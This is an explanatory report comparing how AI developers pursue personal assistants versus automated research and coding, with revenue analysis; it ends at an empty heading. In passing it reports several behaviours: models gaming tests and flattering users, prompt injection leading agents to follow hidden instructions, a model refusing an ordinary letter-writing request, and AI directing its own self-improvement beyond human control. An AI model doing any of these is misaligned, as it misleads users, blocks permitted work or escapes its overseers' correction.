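# Personal AI assistants and AI that automates research and software work: do developers follow different strategies?

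## What separates a personal AI assistant from AI that does research and software work?

A personal AI assistant is software that helps one person with everyday tasks, such as answering email, booking travel or planning meals. AI that does research and software work takes over tasks from programmers and scientists, including those who develop AI. Both run on large language models, which are programs trained on an enormous body of writing to produce text one fragment at a time. The companies that train these models emphasize different uses in public. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, promises a personal agent for everyone. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes about AI that might one day develop its own successors. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, talks a good deal about both uses. If the companies' strategies also differ, that affects who gets the strongest models and what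 can go wrong with them.

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people used the same chat window for personal requests, such as recipes, and for computer code. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's account of how it uses its own models, describes how the company's programmers copied short snippets of code from such chatbots into their own files. In February 2025, Anthropic previewed Claude Code, which edits and runs programs itself. Personal agents for the general public came later. Meta launched Muse on September 8, 2026, and OpenAI launched its "dots" three weeks after that.

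### How a language model becomes an agent

Training starts with pretraining. A neural network is essentially a very long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The developer has it repeatedly predict the next fragment of a text, across a large part of everything people have written. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make the right answer slightly more likely. A network that predicts well has learned grammar, facts and a fair amount of programming. But it only continues text, so it may respond to a question with another question.

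Later stages turn this into something useful. Developers usually train the model on examples of good answers first, and then apply *reinforcement learning*, in which the model tries things and the developer adjusts it towards what scores higher. The score can come from people who pick the better of two answers, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. OpenAI's September 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, attributes the result to pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, which means making a model behave as people intend.

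A score only approximates what the developer wants, so a model can learn to raise its score in unwanted ways. If raters reward flattery, the model drifts into *sycophancy*, a tendency to say what pleases the user instead of what is true or useful. A model can also learn to fool the tests instead of fixing the program. Both are forms of *misalignment*, in which a model pursues goals or takes actions that its developers and users did not intend.

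Training a model produces a file of numbers, called weights. A developer can keep the file on its own servers and charge for access, or it can publish the file, in which case the model has *open weights* and anyone can download and run it. Meta published the weights of its Llama models for years but kept their successor, Muse Spark, closed, a change that *Life After Llama* describes. A *frontier model* is one at or near the highest capability that exists at the time, whether or not its developer has released it.

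A chatbot stops after answering, while an agent uses tools and memory to work through many steps. A surrounding program gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a web browser, a calendar or a command line. The model writes a request to use a tool, the program runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes its next request. This loop can run for hours. Memory needs a separate system because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. InfoQ (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra has an experimental feature for programming work that carries notes from one window to the next and keeps earlier windows searchable.

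The same loop makes a new kind of attack possible. The model receives web pages and emails as text, just as it receives its user's instructions, and it has no certain way to tell them apart. In *prompt injection*, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or file, and the model mistakes them for its user's. Tarek Sheasha, an engineer and vice-president at Meta, writes in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (2026) that the Muse team designed the system assuming that the agent may already be under attack.

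A *personal agent* is an assistant that remembers its user and acts through the user's accounts, for example to send email or buy things. A *coding agent* is a model that independently writes, runs and corrects software over many steps.

### Two tasks and two strategies

Suppose a parent asks a personal agent to plan the family's dinners for the week and buy the groceries. Fortune (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has described a similar use at home, where his agent plans weekend baking recipes for him and his daughter and orders the ingredients. The parent's agent might start by checking the calendar to see who is in each evening. It recalls a guest's dietary restrictions from a conversation weeks ago. It can turn a recipe video that the parent saved on Instagram into a grocery list, an example from Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), and then open a browser and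 fill a basket. Muse checks with its user before it buys anything, so the agent waits for the parent to agree. It can then pay with a single-use card number.

In one large software project in April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's systems and cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. According to Anthropic, the engineer who oversaw the work estimated that a human would have needed four years, much of it to learn unfamiliar code. A software migration, in which a company moves a big program to a new language or database, similarly involves thousands of small changes, each of which either works or does not.

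Training experiments can run this way too. Anthropic gives every new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks Claude to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster.

The *assistant strategy* means building AI mainly to serve large numbers of individuals in their daily lives. The *automation strategy* means building AI mainly to do software, research and business work with little human direction. Four features separate the two strategies, and the shopping and the software fixes differ on all four.

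The two kinds of system differ in who directs them. In the kitchen example, the person who will eat the dinner directs the assistant and can step in before it spends any money. With millions of users, such agents serve millions of unrelated purposes, which is what Zuckerberg has in mind when he writes, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, that every person should be able to direct superintelligence. In the software example, one engineer sets a goal and the system finds the method. Even when Claude ran a whole project in AI safety research, proposing and testing its own hypotheses, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. People still direct automated work, but fewer of them are involved and they make only a few large decisions.

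The two also differ in who pays. Muse is free for most uses, with plans at $20 and $100 a month for heavy users. It has no advertising, though Meta is looking at ways to earn money from commerce, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Employers mostly pay for automated work. For example, OpenAI sells businesses a product called Presence, which it describes as a way to put agents to work on customer and internal workflows (OpenAI, 2026). Sometimes the employer is the AI developer itself, as with the 800 fixes.

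The two also differ in how developers measure success. There is no written standard for a good week of dinners, so the developer learns whether the parent is satisfied from her ratings or from whether she keeps using the product. A machine can check errors per day and seconds per training run without asking anyone. This suits reinforcement learning well, since it needs a score for every attempt. Much research has no such number, and a person still has to judge the results.

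The last distinguishing feature is where the system is first used. A personal assistant has to work on the phones of ordinary people, who won't read instructions. AI that automates research and software work can be used first inside the company developing it, by expert programmers who are building the next model.

### Hard cases

These features are tendencies, and most products have some of both kinds. Muse, which Meta pitches to billions of people with no technical experience, runs on its own Linux computer in the cloud, where it can compile code it has written. If a user wants it to work with a service that Meta has not connected, it can write the connection itself, Sheasha explains. When a user asks for help lowering a bill, Muse may carry out a small software project without the user knowing. Programming is one of the most general ways for an agent to get things done on a computer, so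 a personal agent that could not program would be weak.

Coding agents also reach individuals. OpenAI's $500-a-month plan for heavy users includes a faster version of its coding agent, Codex (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*). The buyer may be a freelance programmer or a hobbyist. Zuckerberg says his eight-year-old already codes her own ideas with Meta's technology. She directs the system, judges the result and uses it first at home, so it counts as a personal assistant by every test except the task.

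OpenAI's dots are even harder to classify. They schedule meetings, arrange travel and help with budgets, but they also debug computer systems and write software, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. People can reach them through the office tools Slack and Microsoft Teams. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, compared delegating to a dot with delegating to an engineer or a chief of staff. His head of product, Thibault Sottiaux, wants a single personal agent that helps with "everything in your life", including work, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Executes Complex Workflows*.

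Sorting products into two categories therefore won't tell us much about whether developers' strategies differ. Both definitions depend on the word "mainly", which refers to where a developer puts its money, staff and computers when it cannot do everything. How it divides its computers is probably the best evidence of its priorities, because both uses need the same ones.

### Compute, internal deployment and self-improvement

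Compute means computing power, in practice time on specialised chips. A developer divides it between serving, which is running finished models to answer users, and research. Research includes training new models and running the many smaller experiments that show what is worth training. The stock of chips is fixed in the short run, so using more of them for serving leaves fewer for research.

Personal agents increase the compute needed to serve users, because they keep working after the user has closed the app. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, told Axios that the paid plans help cover the cost of the compute used by the heaviest users. For research, Anthropic argues that large-scale progress depends mostly on how fast a developer can run experiments and how many it can run at once. Meta leans towards assistants, but in 2025 Zuckerberg also promised its new laboratory "by far the greatest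 compute per researcher", according to investingLive's *Meta CEO Zuckerberg*.

The two sides compete for chips, but over a longer period each helps the other. Subscriptions pay for more chips, and conversations with users can become training data (Muse's users can opt out of this). More research leads to better models to sell. A developer that gave either side no chips at all would soon hurt the other.

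*Internal deployment* is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before or without public release. Both strategies involve it. Meta's staff began testing Muse as a product on themselves in early 2026, giving it their inboxes and calendars, which Sheasha admits "didn't always work out as planned". Anthropic's charts of its own productivity mark a period of "internal access" to Claude Mythos Preview, separate from its release, and the company's researchers used that model to do research. Such use makes serving compute hard to distinguish from research compute, because a chip does the same computation for a researcher's request as for a parent's, and only the purpose of the request makes it research.

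*Research automation* is the use of AI to do the work of developing AI, from writing code to choosing experiments. A developer can automate the coding while people still choose every experiment. The most complete form is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems design and develop their own successors and each generation speeds up the next. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. Anthropic says that it has not reached this point and that Claude still falls well short of people in choosing goals. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a more doubtful article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, considers the prospect distant. It reports that many observers think agents that carry out engineers' requests are a long way from agents that manage the entire endeavour.

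The worry about recursive self-improvement is *loss of control*, meaning that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, either temporarily or permanently. Anthropic itself names this risk. If people no longer build each model themselves, they have fewer chances to notice its faults, and a fault in one generation could affect the next.

A coding agent that a developer uses in its own lab can help it build its next model sooner, and that model will probably be better at the same work. A personal agent that orders groceries does little to speed up the next model beyond bringing in money and data, even if it serves ten million families.

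## What do the developers say they are building, and for whom?

Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has emphasized the difference between the two strategies more than any other head of an AI company. In July 2025 he published a letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, which promised everyone an AI that helps with their own goals. He wrote that others in the industry, whom he didn't name, think superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) "should be directed centrally towards automating all valuable work", leaving humanity to live "on a dole of its output".

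Such statements are partly advertising and are not binding, but they show what each company wants to be judged by. In several cases they also undercut the company's own marketing.

### Meta

Zuckerberg expanded the letter into a 6,500-word essay for Meta, *The Future is for Everyone*, dated August 10, 2026. In it he also argues about regulation, warning that delaying American releases by even a month could cost the country its lead. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for "mandatory safety testing", according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

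Zuckerberg's essay describes an agent that works around the clock on its user's health, career, finances and relationships. He also promises tools for making things and starting businesses, a tutor in every subject, and a way for ordinary people to take part in scientific research. Billions of people would get free versions. People who wanted more computing power would bid for it at auction, which he says would keep the price as low as possible. The intended users are individuals and small businesses.

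Each user is supposed to direct their own agent. Zuckerberg defines alignment as "helping each person achieve their goals, not ours", within legal and safety limits. He complains that a rival's model refused to help write a letter to parents considering a school, on the grounds that standardized testing is unethical.

He also says that superintelligence will contribute most through "invention, not automation". Computing power is finite, so he thinks people will get more from using it to invent valuable things than from using it to do existing jobs. I'm not sure his own examples support this distinction. He expects small groups of people with agents to run companies "at significant scale", and companies to employ fewer people each. Their agents would do work that employees do today, so this is also automation, though the customer would be a founder instead of a large corporation.

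Recursive self-improvement fits the pitch even less well. Zuckerberg opened the 2025 letter by reporting "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves". In the 2026 essay he argues that any lab will fall behind if it doesn't let its AI direct substantial computing power towards self-improvement. He reasons that a self-improving system might learn to get a hundred times more intelligence out of each gigawatt, and could then outmatch everyone else with a fraction of the world's chips. Meta therefore intends to use some of its computing power for self-improvement, but to reserve most of it for people's own goals.

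He adds that an AI engaged in recursive self-improvement is "by definition directing and advancing its own goals", and that this is not inherently harmful as long as people hold more power overall. The rule that people direct the AI therefore has an exception for what may be its most powerful use. OpenAI and Anthropic, which advertise their automated research more, both insist that people supervise it.

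In *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported two different criticisms of the essay. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI safety, said that Meta's path ends in "human replacement and disempowerment". Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agreed with Zuckerberg about open-source AI but said that only Meta would benefit if everyone used systems it designed.

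### OpenAI

In October 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set goals of building an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* reports that in the same presentation, Altman promised a personal AGI to help people at work and in everyday life. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of what people can do with their minds.

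Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, set out three goals: build an automated researcher, accelerate the economy, and "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI". They expect that within a few years, AI that does AI research will determine the pace of progress. They also want this AI to help with alignment, which they regard as a hard research problem in its own right.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines an intern as a system that people direct and that can complete clearly specified pieces of research, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had met its goal of building one.

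OpenAI's 2028 goal has become harder to define. In 2025, The Decoder described it as a fully autonomous researcher that could run independent projects. In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki wrote only that by March 2028 AI systems "may" be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research, in tandem with its staff. In September, OpenAI described a researcher that works under human supervision. "Fully autonomous" may have been the reporter's phrase, so OpenAI has perhaps scaled back its goal less than the wording suggests. But AI that shares research with staff is a more modest goal than AI that runs its own projects, and anyone checking in March 2028 whether OpenAI succeeded will need to know which one it meant.

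OpenAI also says it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that having useful automated research is not a reason to rush toward it.

OpenAI's own staff will use the automated researcher first, while the personal AGI is for the public. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) states the aim of putting general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible", and OpenAI's *AI for human agency* also promises access to every business and country. OpenAI argues that automated research can make advanced AI cheap enough for people everywhere to afford. On this account, automating research is a way to deliver the personal AGI, so the two projects are part of one strategy.

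OpenAI's plans for its public products have changed before. The Decoder reported in 2025 that Altman had no plans for a business model based on advertising. OpenAI has since introduced a free version of ChatGPT with ads, and in *AI for human agency* it presents that version as part of its mission.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives no comparable target date. Anthropic says it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, and that recursive self-improvement is "not inevitable" but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. It would like the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development, and expects that it would do so if the other leading developers verifiably did the same.

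Anthropic describes three possible futures. In the first, which it considers unlikely, progress stalls and today's abilities spread through the economy. In the second, which it thinks is probably where things are heading, AI does most of the work of developing AI while people choose the research directions and judge the results. In the third, AI systems build their own successors, and people mostly oversee and check a "virtual lab" that the systems run.

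These descriptions rarely mention individual users. When Anthropic describes who gains, it usually describes organizations. It says a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of 1,000 with today's models, and could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000 with further automation. Anthropic says it can't predict what fully automated AI development would mean for most people's daily lives.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as indicated by the "PBC" after its name in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Its stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This doesn't specify who will use its products, but organizational customers account for more than 80% of its revenue, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*.

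An S-1 is the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it first sells shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who read Anthropic's filing closely, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. That is much more committed than "not inevitable". Companies use these filings to warn investors about everything that could go wrong, so I read the part about losing as at least as much a fear as a plan.

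Zuckerberg also argues that a developer must pursue AI self-improvement if its competitors do. Meta and Anthropic have both reached this conclusion, though they are usually seen as being at opposite ends of the industry. OpenAI's belief that AI research by AI will set the pace of progress also supports this view.

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and SpaceXAI

Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, has promised both an assistant and scientific discovery. In a May 2025 post about a "universal AI assistant", its co-founder Demis Hassabis wrote that he wanted to turn the Gemini app into a helper that performs everyday tasks. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reports that he gave up daily control of the lab in 2026 to concentrate on the future of AGI. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left at the same time to start Discovery Loop, which aims to accelerate and eventually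 automate machine learning research. The company plans to improve its own AI first. Google is supplying it with money and computing power, so Google also has a stake in research automation outside its own lab.

Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, calls his aim "humanist superintelligence". In the November 2025 essay that introduced the term, he described AI that always serves people, stays within set limits and tends to specialize. His examples were a companion for everyone, expert medical diagnosis and cheap clean energy. Only the companion is an assistant in the sense used here. But he rules out, at least as a goal, the open-ended autonomy that a self-improving system would need.

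Elon Musk's AI company, SpaceXAI, has stated the most complete version of the automation strategy. In August 2025, when the company was still called xAI, Musk announced Macrohard, a software company to be staffed entirely by AI. The name is a joke about Microsoft, but he said the project was very real. He reasoned that because a software company makes no physical goods, AI should in principle be able to simulate all of it. A coding agent replaces some of a programmer's work, while Macrohard would also replace the manager who assigns the work and the colleagues who test and sell the result.

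### How accurate is Meta's description of its rivals?

Zuckerberg's criticism of his rivals shifted from their beliefs to their customers between the two texts. In 2025 he wrote that they believe a central authority should use AI to automate all valuable work. In 2026 he wrote that "most other labs" build for companies, governments and other institutions.

The claim about customers fits Anthropic fairly well, and Macrohard too, but not the stated aims of the other three. OpenAI promises a personal AGI to everyone on Earth, Google a universal assistant and Microsoft a companion. All three also sell to institutions, and Zuckerberg could reply that this is where their effort really goes. He would need evidence from their budgets to show that, because they describe their aims differently.

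Zuckerberg's charge that others want to automate all valuable work has more support. OpenAI's founding Charter of 2018 defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and Zuckerberg's phrase may well echo it. Macrohard applies the same ambition to one industry. OpenAI now rejects the charge. Altman and Pachocki write that "entirely automating everything" would be unfulfilling and dangerous, and that people should keep deciding what is worth doing. This denial is narrow, because a company could automate nearly all paid work and still leave people to choose the goals.

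The "dole" also has some basis in what developers have said. Musk has predicted since 2023 that AI will make jobs optional and provide a "universal high income". In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei described an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. He raised this as one possibility among several and did not recommend it.

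The accusation of central direction is the weakest. Altman says he wants people to hold power over superintelligence in a decentralized way. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* calls for a "balance of power" that no small group can dominate. Zuckerberg uses the same phrase when he argues that wide access keeps people safe. A fair objection is that access to a product is different from control over it. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* points out that Altman doesn't mention competing providers, so OpenAI could remain the central supplier and still call itself a force for decentralization. Lane made much the same criticism of Meta.

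### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, the question of who directs these systems became a public dispute. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had raised it in a lecture at Harvard in October. He attacked what he called a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people share this view because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. OpenAI published the lecture on its website, though Ball notes in *The Silent Consensus* (2026) that the views are his own.

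*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on November 25, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems, citing unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. Mills contrasted this view with public statements by Anthropic's rivals. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Altman said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Musk, however, expects superintelligence to leave humans "like pet Labradors".

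Mills also collected public remarks by Amodei. In February 2026, Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research projects and that "they'll be ordering humans" around. He has also said there will be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

Amodei replied the same day, as Castro (2026) reported for Newsweek in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to "surrender human free will", and wrote that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify sacrificing "legitimacy or self-determination". He considers letting AI govern society "a terrible idea", but his view of letting it complete a task, such as driving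 a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish, is "mixed", according to Constantin (2026) in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. He also thinks that people may need to limit how autonomously AI builds its successors.

He then accused rival executives, whom he didn't name, of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". He wrote that they repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Suleyman agreed with his criticism of the slogans.

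Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) observed that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. His distinction accounts for most of them. Turning over a safety-critical decision can simply mean letting a car brake by itself. An AI that distributes a society's resources is harder to describe as completing a task, and an AI that leads research and gives people orders falls somewhere in between. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit.

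Some of the confusion comes from mistaking a prediction for a wish. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes an unnamed developer at a large lab who expects AI to rule humanity but says, "It's not my preferred outcome." A reporter could easily describe this developer as a supporter of AI rule.

The chief executives disagree less than their quarrel suggests. Altman and Amodei have both called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. But OpenAI has a deadline for its automated researcher, which partly supports Amodei's complaint about slogans. The table shows what each developer has said it wants. Some entries in the last column are inferred because the developer's statements are vague.

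| Developer | Stated aim | Intended user | Who is to direct the system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | A personal agent for everyone, plus enough self-improvement to compete | Billions of individuals and small businesses | Each user, except that a self-improving AI would direct itself |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher by March 2028, a faster economy and a personal AGI | Its own researchers first; then individuals, businesses and countries | Its staff in research, each user elsewhere |
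| Anthropic | Advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, with AI doing more of the development | Humanity in general; in practice mostly organizations | People, who set goals and supervise |
| Google DeepMind | A universal assistant and AGI | The general public and scientists | The user, for the assistant |
| Microsoft | "Humanist superintelligence" within set limits | Individuals, and specialists in fields such as medicine | People, with little autonomy for the AI |
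| SpaceXAI | Macrohard, a software company staffed by AI | Buyers of software | AI for the daily work, under the company's owners |

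## Do products and revenue show two separate strategies?

Sales are harder to exaggerate than mission statements, and more sales figures have been public since October 2026. Anthropic published detailed accounts that month when it applied to sell shares to the public. In November, OpenAI disclosed how its revenue divides between businesses and consumers. Meta and Google earn most of their revenue from advertising in their older products, so their new products are better evidence of their AI strategies than their revenue is.

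### What one user brings in

In February 2026, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, and about 50 million of them paid. In *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, the programmer Willison (2026) starts from these numbers to explain why both companies sought business customers.

At $20 a month, 50 million subscribers bring in $12 billion a year, or about $13 for each of the 900 million users. The real total depends on how many people chose OpenAI's $8 or $200 plan instead, but either way it is small compared with what developers spend. Willison estimates that to cover $1 trillion of infrastructure, a developer would need one to two billion subscribers paying $10 to $20 a month for four years.

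Developers usually price automated work by the *token*, a short piece of text that a model processes as a unit. They charge for the tokens a model reads and those it writes, so a coding agent that works for hours costs far more than a conversation.

Willison calculated that 30 days of his own use would have cost $1,199.79 in Claude Code and $980.37 in Codex at list token prices. He paid $200 in total for flat-rate plans with the two companies. He found that large employers don't get similar discounts, though he had assumed they did. Anthropic now charges them $20 a month per employee plus the list price of every token, and dates this change to November 2025. In April 2026, OpenAI aligned Codex pricing with its own token prices.

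An employer whose programmer works like Willison therefore pays each vendor about $1,000 a month, as much as 50 ordinary subscribers pay. A million such programmers would bring in as much a month as all of ChatGPT's paying subscribers did in February. Willison calls himself a moderately heavy user, so most employees will cost less, and an employer who sees the bill may cut back. *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (Axios, 2026) cites a consultant who said a client accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month.

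Every token uses computing power, whoever pays for it, so revenue is not the same as profit. A metered price rises with the cost, but a flat subscription leaves the developer to absorb the cost of its heaviest users. In March 2026, Axios' *The AI spending flip* reported that OpenAI was losing money on consumers because it subsidized their tokens. Always-on personal agents make this problem worse. When OpenAI launched Dots, it also lowered the usage limits for new customers on its $200 plan.

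Advertising brings in money from people who will never subscribe. OpenAI's ads reached $1 billion in annualized revenue by the end of August 2026, less than 200 days after they started, according to *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (孙, 2026). Annualized revenue is a recent period's sales scaled up to a full year. The $1 billion works out to about 90 cents a year for each of roughly 1.1 billion free users, and it could grow a great deal. At $10 a year per free user, ads would bring in $11 billion, nearly as much as the February figure for subscriptions.

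A personal agent can also earn a commission on what it buys for its user. At an illustrative rate of 2%, a household that spent $1,000 a year through its agent would bring in $20. It would have to spend $12,000 to bring in as much as a subscriber. Meta is still only exploring commissions for Muse.

| Source of revenue | Yield per person per year | People needed for $12 billion a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
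| Subscription at $20 a month | $240 | 50 million |
| Coding agents at list price, with Willison's level of use | About $12,000 per vendor | 1 million |
| Advertising at OpenAI's rate in August 2026 | About $0.90 | About 13 billion |
| 2% commission on $1,000 of purchases (hypothetical) | $20 | 600 million |

No company can reach 13 billion users, so advertising must earn far more per person before it can pay for frontier models. Google has shown that higher earnings per person are possible in web search. A developer that starts without an advertising business has a strong reason to sell to programmers first.

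### OpenAI

OpenAI released its coding agent Codex in the spring of 2025, while also working on video generation, a web browser and devices. In March 2026, according to Axios, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was considering shifting its focus from these consumer projects to business customers. The company has since put more resources into Codex and dropped projects including its video app, according to 孙. By November it was promoting Codex to businesses in direct competition with Anthropic (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers*, 2026, citing Reuters).

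The change quickly showed up in revenue. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes the growth to new models, steep price cuts and a greater focus on agents that automate work. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said business revenue had doubled from the previous quarter, consumer revenue had risen 20%, and each now supplied about half the total.

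Business revenue was half of the $10 billion total after doubling, so in the previous quarter it must have been about $2.5 billion, and consumer revenue about $4.2 billion. Their sum, $6.7 billion, matches the second-quarter total in 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026). Business customers therefore went from a little over a third of OpenAI's revenue to half of it in three months, and they supplied about three quarters of the growth.

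OpenAI does not appear to be abandoning consumers. At 20% growth a quarter, its consumer business would double in a year. ChatGPT added about 22 million paying users in the third quarter, reaching roughly 100 million out of 1.2 billion weekly users. If ads supplied about $250 million of the quarter's $5 billion in consumer revenue, each paying user spent between $16 and $18 a month, close to the $20 in the simple calculation.

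The split between consumers and businesses also depends on who pays. A freelance programmer probably counts as a consumer, and an office worker who plans a holiday on a company account as a business customer. OpenAI's finance chief, Friar, places its personal agent on the business side. Friar named coding and cybersecurity products as the source of the business growth, and said OpenAI was beginning to bring assistants such as Dots into companies (杨 (2026), in *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*).

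OpenAI launched Dots on September 29, 2026, for Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers. Each dot has its own cloud computer and can use Codex. *OpenAI launches dots AI assistant to take on Meta's Muse* (Fried, 2026) describes the first customers as high-end subscribers, mostly developers. On stage, Altman called booking plane tickets "trivial" for such an agent.

The technology writer Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's Dots Dichotomy*, found this confusing, because the dots have cute, colorful faces but OpenAI presented them mainly as help with office work. He suspects that OpenAI could not decide whether to compete with Meta's agent or with SpaceXAI's Grok Bot, and chose both. Capelouto (2026), in *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor*, instead saw OpenAI betting that it could turn its huge consumer base into an advantage in agents. That reading gained some support when OpenAI opened Dots to $20-a-month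 subscribers on December 2, as Fortune reported.

Neither half of OpenAI's business covers its costs. The company's operating loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third. Fortune also reported that annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, so the autumn surge may have been partly a one-off.

### Anthropic

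Anthropic has earned most of its revenue from people using its products for work since it began to grow quickly. In February 2026, a year after its preview, Claude Code was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year, out of Anthropic's annualized total of $14 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026). That is about 18%, but it excludes revenue from other companies' coding tools that run on Claude. Willison cites an August 2025 report that two such customers, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, which both compete with Claude Code, accounted for $1.2 billion of Anthropic's annualized $4 billion at the time.

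Anthropic then extended the same approach to general office work with Claude Cowork, an agent for people who don't program. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, attributes the company's growth to Claude Code and Cowork together. Anthropic's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025. In 2026, it was $4.7 billion in the first quarter, $11.6 billion in the second and $17 billion in the third.

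Anthropic filed its S-1 on October 26, 2026, and had filed its third amendment, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), by November 17. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that usage-based sales made up 80% of revenue in the first half of the year. This figure is different from the share of revenue that comes from organizations, which exceeds 80%. A company that pays a fixed fee for each employee counts only toward the organization share, while a lone developer who buys tokens counts only toward the usage-based share.

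More than 1,900 Anthropic customers each generated at least $1 million in revenue in the year to September 30, and about 250 of them generated at least $10 million. The five largest customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Fried (2026) in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*. Revenue for those months was $33.2 billion, so the five averaged about $1.7 billion each.

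Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues, in *Three Strategic Bets on AI’s Future*, used app-store data to estimate that Claude's phone app had 2.5 million daily users in December 2025, each worth $27.75 a year, or about $70 million a year in total. The estimate leaves out people who subscribe on the web, and the app has probably grown since. Even so, one of the five largest customers brings in more than twenty times as much. 杨 writes that Anthropic has no consumer business, which is an understandable mistake but not literally true. Anthropic also sells no advertising, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, found no sign in the filing that it plans to.

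Some risk factors in the filing follow directly from selling work by the token. Many customers have made no long-term commitment and can leave or cut back at any time, while Anthropic's own contracts for computing power run for years. Those commitments came to $895.4 billion by November, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). One quarter's extra spending on chips was enough to turn a $974 million operating profit into a loss. Anthropic also says it expects growth to slow, possibly significantly.

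Anthropic wants to give Claude assignments that last for weeks and eventually to run millions of copies at once. It also warns investors that human reviewers may not keep up with such systems, and that nobody yet knows when an agent's actions legally bind the company using it. Both warnings could also apply to personal agents, but Anthropic is describing agents that work at the scale of a workforce.

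### The contest for business customers

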